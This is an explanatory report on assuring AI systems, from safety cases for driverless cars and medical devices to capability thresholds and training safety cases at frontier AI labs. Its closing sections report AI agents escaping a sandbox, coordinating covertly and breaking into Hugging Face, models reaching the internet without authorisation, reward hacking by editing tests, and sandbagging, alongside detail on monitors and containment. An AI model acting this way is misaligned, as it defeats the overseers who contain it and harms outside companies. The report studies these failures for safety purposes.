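Parts of the 2008 framework do not suit most AI. A program that approves loans does not need to imitate a brain, so rating its psychological and physiological fidelity would reveal little about its safety. A team would learn more from rating the quality of the program's training data, or how the program handles applicants unlike any in that data. Evidence can also go out of date quickly, because test results may no longer apply after a developer retrains the program. The team then has to measure the gaps again.

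The nine data items transfer more easily. A bank could require its program to approve equally creditworthy applicants at similar rates regardless of ethnicity, set a maximum difference between those rates, and test whether the program stays within it. The framework would help the bank track the requirement and the evidence, but the bank, its regulator or the public would still have to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

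Shaneyfelt and colleagues presented the benefits largely as avoiding failed programmes, legal battles, limits on research and vulnerable products. This gives developers a practical reason to take ethics seriously, but some harms never affect the developer. If a loan program treats applicants unfairly and nobody finds out, the product may still succeed. To catch such cases, a team would have to rate the harm to applicants separately from the harm to the project, which the 2008 case studies did not do consistently.

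Sandia's conference work since 2008 includes *Surety and protocols for ethical analyses* (2009) and *Ethical mindsets for Military AI and ML teams* (2024). Their public records contain only titles and catalogue details, so they are not evidence that anyone put the framework into practice.

*An Ethics-Based Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence* proposes a different approach for the use of generative AI at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another Department of Energy laboratory. It recommends training staff and setting up a council modelled on the boards that review research on human subjects. The council would examine each project for privacy, fairness, safety, security and other concerns. It can consider whether a project should go ahead, a question that is hard to express as a gap between a criterion and a test result. But its members would still need evidence about how well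 the system works, and the nine data items would be a reasonable way to organise it.

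## Assuring vehicles, aircraft and medical devices that learn, from 2016

Sandia's framework starts with a written requirement and then measures how far the system falls short of it. Engineers who wanted to use neural networks in cars, aircraft and hospitals had trouble with both steps, because nobody writes the rules by which a network recognises a pedestrian, and the worst failures are too rare to measure in ordinary testing.

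### What learning breaks

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes three checks that engineers make on conventional critical software: that the specification covers everything the system must do, that the code does what the specification says, and that any code the specification doesn't require is harmless. For example, an inspector can point to a line in an autopilot program and ask which requirement it serves.

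She can't do this with a neural network. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights, which a training program adjusts until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples. Developers hope it will also be right in similar cases, but they can't find out why by reading the weights.

They can still write requirements for the network as a whole, although it is hard to turn an everyday idea into something testable. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that must identify pedestrians in their correct position when it is 50 metres from a crossing. For the network, this becomes a requirement that the box it draws around each person in the camera image be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.

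The network learns from its data whatever the requirements leave out. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind program for detecting acute kidney failure, whose reported accuracy was impressive. Men made up 93.6% of the patients in its training data, so its average accuracy was weak evidence of how well it would work for women.

The inputs can also drift after approval. Some programs predict whether a COVID-19 patient in intensive care will die, and their accuracy depends on which patients the hospital admits. Hospitals admit different patients when beds run short, so the predictions can get worse even though the program hasn't changed.

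Other systems change because they keep learning in use or because the developer retrains them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the US Department of Defense and the non-profit MITRE Corporation, makes a system's assured status depend on continued monitoring and re-testing.

### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

Engineers can bring these concerns together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case contains claims about the system, evidence from tests and other observations, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. Large claims usually rest on smaller ones, so a critic can challenge a particular step.

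Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York developed the AMLAS method for components that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage adds a piece to the safety case. The team withholds one set of data from the developers until verification, so that they can't tune the component to pass.

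*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies the whole method to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, one network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that differ too much from the training data. If the first network detects a pedestrian and the second accepts the image, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

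A shortened version of the safety case looks like this:

- **Claim:** SMIRK brakes when the car is about to hit a pedestrian, and only then. The setting is a simulated rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.
- **Argument:** The claim can fail if SMIRK misses a pedestrian or brakes for something harmless ("ghost braking"). It holds if both are rare on images that represent this road, and if the complete system brakes promptly.
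- **Evidence:** Checks on the images, results from about 209,000 verification images, and simulated drives.

The main results on the verification images were as follows:

| Measure | Limit | Pedestrian network alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
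| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The pedestrian network alone produced too many false detections. Adding the anomaly detector cut them from 330 to 23 within 80 metres, but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Borg and colleagues accepted this partly because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses, but can do almost nothing about ghost braking. The same tradeoff could be a bad one in a car with no driver.

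The safety case has some weak steps. Borg and colleagues took the 93% limit from an example in the York guidance and then confirmed that SMIRK could work with it, so the limit isn't based on a decision about how many injuries are acceptable. Their written requirement also allows two or more misses in at most 1% of image sequences, but their results table allows 3%. The combined system's rate is 2.3%, which meets the limit in the table but not the one in the written requirement.

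The averages also hide a large difference between men and women, so a requirement that covers only the average can't detect it. Across all distances, the anomaly detector raised the number of missed men from 54 to 2,600, but the number of missed women only from 74 to 87. There were about 67,600 images of each, so the combined system missed nearly 4% of the men and about 0.1% of the women.

In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, SMIRK always started braking as soon as it should have, but the car still hit the pedestrian twice. In one collision, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, which barely slowed down. Both drives met the requirement, which is only that SMIRK brakes.

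The simulator limits what the other tests can show. Its road contains only what somebody puts there. In the simulated drives, the objects that were not supposed to trigger braking were spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, whereas a real road has dogs, prams and plastic bags. The safety case also leaves out deliberate attacks, which Sandia would have covered under hostile environments. Still, Borg and colleagues published their requirements, data and results, which lets outsiders find the weak steps.

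### A simple guard for a learned controller

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to depend on the network as little as possible. They recommend adding a guard, a conventionally engineered monitor that overrides the network when it is about to break a safety rule.

Suppose a neural network flies a drone that must stay inside a block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system tracks the drone's position, and a guard takes over the controls if the drone gets too close to the boundary. Engineers can then show that the drone will stay inside without understanding the network. As with strong links and weak links in a nuclear weapon, safety depends on a few parts that engineers understand well.

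Aviation has been receptive to this idea. Bloomfield and Rushby cite F3269-17, an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft that endorses it. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that an aerospace industry institute has also made recommendations on assuring learned components while they run. The first usable guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency covered only machine learning that assists a human.

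A car is harder to guard because the guard has to know where other people are, and recognising them usually requires machine learning. The engineers then have a second network to worry about. Bloomfield and Rushby compare several designs, which deal differently with a pedestrian whom the main network has missed:

| Design | What happens to the missed pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Learned system alone | Nothing else protects her |
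| Guard that checks the car's plans against the main network's picture of the road | The guard misses her too |
| Guard with its own simple sensor and emergency brake | The car may brake, but it may also brake for harmless objects |
| Second learned system with separate perception, plus the simple guard | The second system may avoid her smoothly, and the simple guard remains as a backup |

A simple guard can avoid some mistakes that a clever system makes. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and never established which way she was moving. A guard that checked only whether something solid was in the way would not have needed to classify her.

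But a simple guard doesn't cover every kind of crash. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency brakes gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at intersections. A sensitive guard can also brake hard needlessly, for example for an empty cardboard box. The last design includes a second learned system partly to prevent this. It could treat the box as an unknown obstacle and change lanes before the emergency brake reacts.

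Nuclear power stations use a similar series of protections. The normal control system runs the plant, another system intervenes when the plant approaches its limits, and an emergency system can shut it down. Engineers have to prove only the emergency system to the highest standard. The other two make expensive shutdowns rare.

Two separate perception systems can still miss the same pedestrian, because some scenes are difficult for any system and act as common-cause failures. In San Francisco, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a driverless Cruise taxi, which then dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included this scenario.

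Stopping isn't always safe either. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency services.

### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a network has a certain property for every input in a range, including inputs nobody has tested.

In an invented example, a network with one input, *x*, and two artificial neurons controls a car's brakes. The first neuron outputs 2*x* − 0.5 and the second outputs 1 − *x*, except that each outputs zero if its result is negative. The car brakes if the two outputs add up to more than 0.75. We want to prove that it brakes for every *x* between 0.4 and 0.6.

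Over this range, the first neuron's output is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's is between 0.4 and 0.6. The total must therefore be at least 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. This bound is too low to prove that the car always brakes, but the actual minimum is higher because the two neurons reach their lowest values at opposite ends of the range.

We can do better by splitting the range in half:

| Range of *x* | Lowest first output | Lowest second output | Total is at least |
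|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Both totals are above 0.75, so these two short calculations show that the car brakes for all of the infinitely many values of *x* in the range.

Verification work can grow very quickly as networks get larger. Each neuron of this kind outputs either zero or a positive number, so 300 neurons have up to 2^300 combinations. Verification programs save time by ruling out large groups of combinations at once.

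Hawkins and colleagues cite the example of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that gives steering advice to unmanned aircraft. Researchers verified a neural network version of it, proving, for instance, that certain regions of its input space contained no inconsistent alerts. The system uses a set of small networks with 300 hidden neurons each. The networks take only a few inputs, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so engineers can write the desired property as a formula.

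Because nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like, researchers working with images usually prove only that the network's answer for a particular image stays the same if every pixel changes by no more than a small amount. Newer programs can prove this for some image classifiers with millions of weights. But as Hawkins and colleagues point out, knowing that one image can tolerate pixel changes of up to 0.06 is little help in predicting how the network will perform in the rain.

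In the 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that these guarantees had not scaled up to the object detector of a self-driving car. Even if they did, a stable answer could still be wrong. For example, a network could mistake a pedestrian for a lamp post and be guaranteed to make the same mistake with slightly different pixels.

Formal verification is therefore most useful for conventional guards and for small networks with a few meaningful inputs, and much less useful for the perception problem that makes driverless cars hard to guard.

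### Approving changes in advance

A medical device manufacturer may have to seek approval again for each significant improvement to a program if the regulator approves only one fixed version. But if the manufacturer can change the program freely, the original approval soon provides little assurance about the version in use.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this through predetermined change control plans. In each plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

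Imagine a program that looks for lung cancer in X-rays. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it for a new type of scanner if the new version finds at least 90% of cancers and gets no more than two percentage points worse for any group of patients. The new version finds 93% overall, up from 91%, but only 86% among women over 70, down from 91%. The manufacturer must keep the old version in use despite the better average. If it wants the program to look for tuberculosis as well, it has to apply again, because the plan doesn't cover that.

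A plan like this depends on the quality of its tests. Suppose a manufacturer tests 20 new versions, all inadequate, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts or collecting fresh test data.

The labels in the data, which are meant to be the correct answers, can also be unreliable. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which a model's measured errors fell by 30% only because the researchers changed how they labelled the images. They first used a majority vote of three specialists, then had the same specialists settle their disagreements.

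Hawkins and colleagues want developers to repeat the deployment stage of AMLAS for every update. They also suggest running a new system alongside the existing one before relying on it. For example, a hospital could try a diagnostic program for six months while clinicians made the decisions and could overrule it. This would catch problems that testing on stored images misses, but only if the clinicians kept using their own judgement.

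### How much testing is enough

Suppose each trial has a probability *p* of failure and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, we need enough trials that a system with a rate of *p* would get through them all only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, taking logarithms gives:

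*n* ≈ 3/*p*

This is why a weapon component needs about 3,000 failure-free tests to support a claim of one failure in 1,000. SMIRK braked in all 25 of its pedestrian drives. If these had been a random sample of drives on its simulated road, they would show only that it fails to brake less than about 11% of the time. Even that bound doesn't apply, because Borg and colleagues chose the drives to cover different combinations of speed, position and direction.

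In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American traffic was killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. With a more exact value of 2.996 in place of 3, the calculation is:

2.996 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet would have to drive this far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was below the human one. With one death, it would have to drive about 435 million miles. To show that it was ten times safer, it would have to drive 2.75 billion miles without a death. Even a fleet that safe might not satisfy the public. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, thought it would be a disaster if driverless cars killed 320 people a year in Germany, where traffic was killing about 3,200.

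Airliners must meet a much stricter standard. Bloomfield and Rushby put the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures at about one in a billion flight hours. They calculate that 1,000 copies of a system, running day and night, would need more than a century to complete a billion hours.

Aircraft engineers get around this by combining tests with what they know about the design. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical argument that starts with 95% confidence that a system has no faults. If the system then runs for a certain time without failing, we can expect it to run about ten times as long without a failure. A manufacturer can use this argument to justify the first year of service with a few aircraft, and then use that year's record to justify the next year with more.

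Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, has criticised arguments that rely only on this growing record. He accepts using the record when there is already well-justified confidence in the design, but notes that early users still face more risk. Gaining that initial confidence is the main difficulty for a driverless car, because nobody can examine the network's weights and become 95% confident that it has no faults. Its developer must therefore rely more heavily on guards and on the record of miles driven.

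### What the crash records show

The best-known records come from Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems (ADS), summarises two comparisons by Waymo researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2024 and 2025). Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, used insurance claims instead of crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives more detail on these comparisons.

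| Study | Driverless miles | Human comparison | Result for Waymo, per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues (2024) | 7.1 million | Crash data, corrected for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury |
| Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) | 25.3 million | Liability claims against all drivers | 88% fewer property damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
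| Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) | 25.3 million | Liability claims against drivers of recent cars with driver-assistance technology | 86% fewer property damage claims, 90% fewer injury claims |
| Kusano and colleagues (2025) | 56.7 million | Human crash rates for eleven types of crash | Largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections |

The two methods have different weaknesses. Crash reports include collisions that other drivers caused, while liability claims mainly cover harm for which the insured driver may be responsible. Either record can also miss a crash if an injured person never reports it or never makes a claim. Both methods give large reductions, which is reassuring.

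Company authorship is a reason to treat the results with caution, but not to dismiss them. If Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10%, the 80% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to 78%. For the reduction to disappear, the human injury rate used for comparison would have to be five times too high.

The mileage is also large enough to measure the rate of ordinary crashes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American average at about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about 119 such crashes in 56.7 million miles. Chance would typically change that number by only about 11, so a reduction of half or more would be easy to detect.

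These studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars cause and suffer fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the places where Waymo operates. They provide much less evidence about other companies, because researchers can calculate a crash rate only if the company publishes its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead, so it can include every company that files American crash reports. This comparison can show that a company has an unusually large share of rear-end crashes, but not whether it crashes more often than human drivers.

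*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that the incident rate for all American autonomous vehicles fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. The total number of incidents nearly doubled because the vehicles drove more than three times as far. The mileage is also an estimate, extrapolated partly from Waymo's announcements. The 2025 rate should not be compared with the human average of 2.1, because it includes any incident with injury or property damage, while the human average omits the many minor collisions that nobody reports to the police.

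Deaths are too rare for the published studies to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect only about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. Waymo announced passing 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. Even a record of no deaths in those 200 million miles would not settle the question, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would have an 11% chance of the same record.

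At that pace, Waymo would have passed 275 million miles by about August 2026. That would be enough only if there had been no deaths. Analysts would also have to decide whether to count crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo car, and apply the same rule to human drivers. The national average includes fast rural roads, whereas Waymo mostly drives in cities. If human drivers in those cities have a lower death rate, Waymo needs more miles to show that it matches them.

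Fewer injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but deaths may not fall by the same proportion. A car could avoid most everyday collisions at intersections and still fail badly in a rare situation, such as a person lying under its wheels. The 275 million miles would also include many versions of the software. Miles driven by an older version are evidence of the current version's safety only if Waymo can show that its updates have not made the cars more dangerous.

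## Safety cases and capability thresholds for general-purpose AI, from 2023

Since 2023, developers of general-purpose AI models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have tried to measure the most dangerous things a model could do and match their safeguards to that danger. These models can do many jobs, such as writing a poem, repairing a program or advising on a chemistry experiment. The owner of a driverless taxi, which has only one job, can count crashes per mile, but there is no similar accident data for the AI disasters that worry people most.

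Some AI developers publish policies describing how they use capability thresholds. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023 and later counted twelve in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

### Thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

The policies rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer says it must strengthen its safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability, including cybersecurity and work with biology and chemistry, and sets two thresholds for each. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

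OpenAI's framework sets no capability threshold for some dangers. OpenAI deals with persuasion through other rules, such as limits on political campaigning, and is still studying long-range autonomy and sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). The framework does not cover equity, dependency or most other headings in Sandia's 2006 list.

According to Fortune (2025), the 2025 version also relaxed OpenAI's rule against releasing any model above "medium" risk. OpenAI would now consider releasing a high-risk model with safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar.

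Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has four thresholds in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026):

| Threshold | What the models could do | What a developer should then show |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make them | Individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
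| New chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | Replace the rare experts needed to develop them | The same, even for well-funded groups |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | The models will not do this |
| Automated research | Replace Anthropic's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Outsiders, employees and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

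The last column contains recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the recommendation for CB-1, but it does not promise to follow all of them alone. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic committed to making its own models acceptably safe whatever its rivals did. It now argues that if a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the world could become more dangerous. It still promises to delay a highly capable model until there is a strong argument that the model is safe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

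Sandia's surety levels also require more protection for systems that could do more damage. An engineer choosing a level can often work out the potential damage from the design, but an AI developer has to test a model to find out what it can do. A capability threshold therefore depends on a measurement that may be too low or come too late.

The consequences also depend on more than a model's abilities. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic offers one underlying model in two versions, Fable 5.2 with strict safeguards and Mythos 5.2 with looser ones for approved customers. Someone with a stolen Mythos password could therefore do more harm than someone with a stolen Fable password, using the same model. Anthropic's misalignment threshold comes closer to Sandia's approach because it accounts for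 how much people rely on a model and what the model can access.

Surety levels specify where confidence should come from, such as trained people or the laws of nature. Anthropic mostly asks for "a strong argument" without prescribing a method. This suits a technology that changes quickly, but Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

### Deciding whether a model has crossed

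On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. The announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), cited recent test results and expert assessments. OpenAI then required monitoring for all use of Astra with tools, without waiting to establish whether the model had this ability.

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*. By this it meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

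Three weeks later, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report published with the model, explains that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic thought these weaknesses limited the new model's ability to stand in for a rare expert.

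Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold has become harder. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it placed the model below the CB-2 threshold but called this judgement much less clear than for previous models. It believed that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The fifth of Sandia's nine data items, the acceptance criterion, would be hard to fill in for this requirement. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but wants Anthropic to state what score would have put it above. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The scores are rising, but we cannot calculate how far they are below the limit unless it is set in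 advance.

MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that most of the case that the model had not reached the CB-2 threshold rested on exercises with human participants. The model had failed to give them good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. These are sensible things to test, but the results depend on who takes part and who grades the work.

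### A threshold that depends on a forecast

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. Suppose better algorithms and more computing power together normally make training nine times as effective each year. Two normal years would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective, so the threshold is an 81-fold increase in one year. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily achieve this, because a shortage of computers can also slow research.

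In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

The estimate uses a slightly different baseline from the policy, but a QMU calculation shows that it gives little assurance that the true value is below the threshold. The margin below the threshold is 2 − 1.9 = 0.1, and the uncertainty on the dangerous side is 2.8 − 1.9 = 0.9. The ratio of margin to uncertainty is about 0.11, and engineers would want it above 1 before relying on the margin.

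*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents. On 9 November, the company reported that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its planned share sale, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research. Using a forecast is also reasonable, because benchmark scores rise only after the research behind them has finished, and Anthropic admits that it has previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check the forecast because, as Zinner points out, the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

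### Three kinds of safety argument

Once a model has dangerous abilities, or might have them, the developer needs a safety case. The arguments for general-purpose models fall into three main kinds:

| Argument | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | Skilled testers try hard to get the dangerous result, with good tools and no safeguards | Somebody later draws out an ability that the testers missed |
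| The safeguards hold | Determined attacks on the safeguards, and records of what they catch | One weakness defeats several layers |
| The model behaves as intended | Tests, records of real use and studies of the network's internal activity | The model behaves differently outside the tests |

The argument from inability is the simplest and can make the other two unnecessary, but it depends on how hard the testers try. In a 2024 review of its early work, included in its policy history, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several answers. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, testers who allow only one attempt could easily conclude that it lacks the ability, even though the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

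The argument also stops holding as models improve. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached the threshold it then had for AI research, and the assessments had become more subjective than it wanted.

The developer can then argue that its safeguards will stop people from using the ability. Anthropic runs programs called classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous material, and it pays outsiders who find ways around them. It also set a goal of building an automated attacker at least as good at getting past the classifiers as all those outsiders combined. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met this goal in October 2026, after comparing the system with bounties it had run from April to September.

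This is useful evidence because it comes from people and programs trying to break the safeguard. But we can't infer from the comparison how many weaknesses both sides missed, or how well the classifiers would resist a government with more time and money.

Safeguards also face a version of the always/never conflict. In early use, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic claims the new safeguards are just as robust, according to Help Net Security. If so, biologists and programmers are getting more help without the model becoming less safe. The drop in blocked requests isn't enough to show that the safeguards are as robust, because a weaker filter would also block fewer requests.

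### Arguing that a model behaves as intended

Safeguards against outsiders help less if the model itself is the danger. Sandia's designers could assume that a fire would not look for a gap in the barrier, but a capable model may look for one while pursuing a goal nobody intended. The developer then needs evidence about the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a detailed example with eight main claims and all three kinds of argument. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent many kinds of catastrophic harm. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended.

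Anthropic makes four supporting claims about the chance of unnoticed misalignment, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately hostile training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models' behaviour. Each claim supports at most "unlikely", but Anthropic combines them to conclude "very unlikely".

Whether combining several kinds of evidence works depends on how independent they are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 10% chance of being badly misaligned, and that it passes a test that a sound model is five times as likely to pass as a misaligned one. The chance of misalignment falls to about 2.2%. If the model passes a second test of the same strength, and the tests' errors are independent, the chance falls to about 0.4%. But if any misaligned model that passes the first test also passes the second, the chance stays at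 about 2.2%. A model's ability to recognise tests would be a common cause of failure for several kinds of evidence.

Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations. The report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. A model may find mistakes in an argument, but we can't treat its approval as independent evidence of its own good behaviour. In its policy, Anthropic recognises the wider problem and calls for very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments.

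### OpenAI's plan for safety cases during training

Safety cases usually support a decision to use a finished system. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes starting earlier, by requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. In this kind of training, a program called a grader rewards the model for successful attempts at a task.

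A model can earn its reward by cheating. For example, a model told to make a program pass its tests might change the tests. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends cleaning up the training tasks and penalising attempts to exploit them, so that cheating isn't rewarded. Developers should also attack their own containment systems, keep tamper-proof records and have a monitoring system that can pause a run automatically.

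The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the release of a finished model or OpenAI's own use of it. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard because new complexity emerges at each level of ability. Even so, the guidelines give a reviewer specific things to check, such as whether anyone could alter the records. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

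### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks) escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This gave OpenAI a strong reason to look at training and testing.

OpenAI had relied on a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate a program from everything outside it. It had also focused its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, so some work with tools had less oversight.

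The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. They had no permission to enter another company's systems, so both isolation and use control had failed.

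Communication between the agents also affects how the risk is calculated. If 1,200 isolated agents each had a small chance of finding a way out, an engineer might treat them as separate trials. Once the agents can share what they learn, they can all use what one of them discovers.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what OpenAI changed. OpenAI paused work in its research systems that could run code or use tools with internet access, and restarted each kind of work only after checking it. It strengthened the barriers around untrusted programs and redesigned its network so that a single break-in should not be enough to reach the internet. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, partly because of early evidence about Astra's abilities.

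In the new monitoring, simple detectors read the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. It expects its staff to stop the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. The company estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

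By November, OpenAI had gone further and concluded that it should train its most advanced models with no live internet access. It now has teams of its strongest models continuously attack the containment system. Cutting the connection is closer to Sandia's exclusion region than filtering is. But OpenAI's barrier still depends on a great deal of software, whereas Sandia could protect its barrier with simple mechanical parts.

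### How well the new monitoring works

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through its new monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If staff had taken another 30 minutes to respond, they would still have had more than a day before the breach.

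The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the system knowing what had happened. A better test was an unplanned escape in September, when a model in training used a mistake in the network settings to reach the internet. The monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, and people responded while the run was still under way. However, the containment had failed again, and a ten-minute attack could have finished before the alert.

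Anthropic had similar problems. On 30 July, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet against users' wishes and entered real companies' systems without authorisation, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*.

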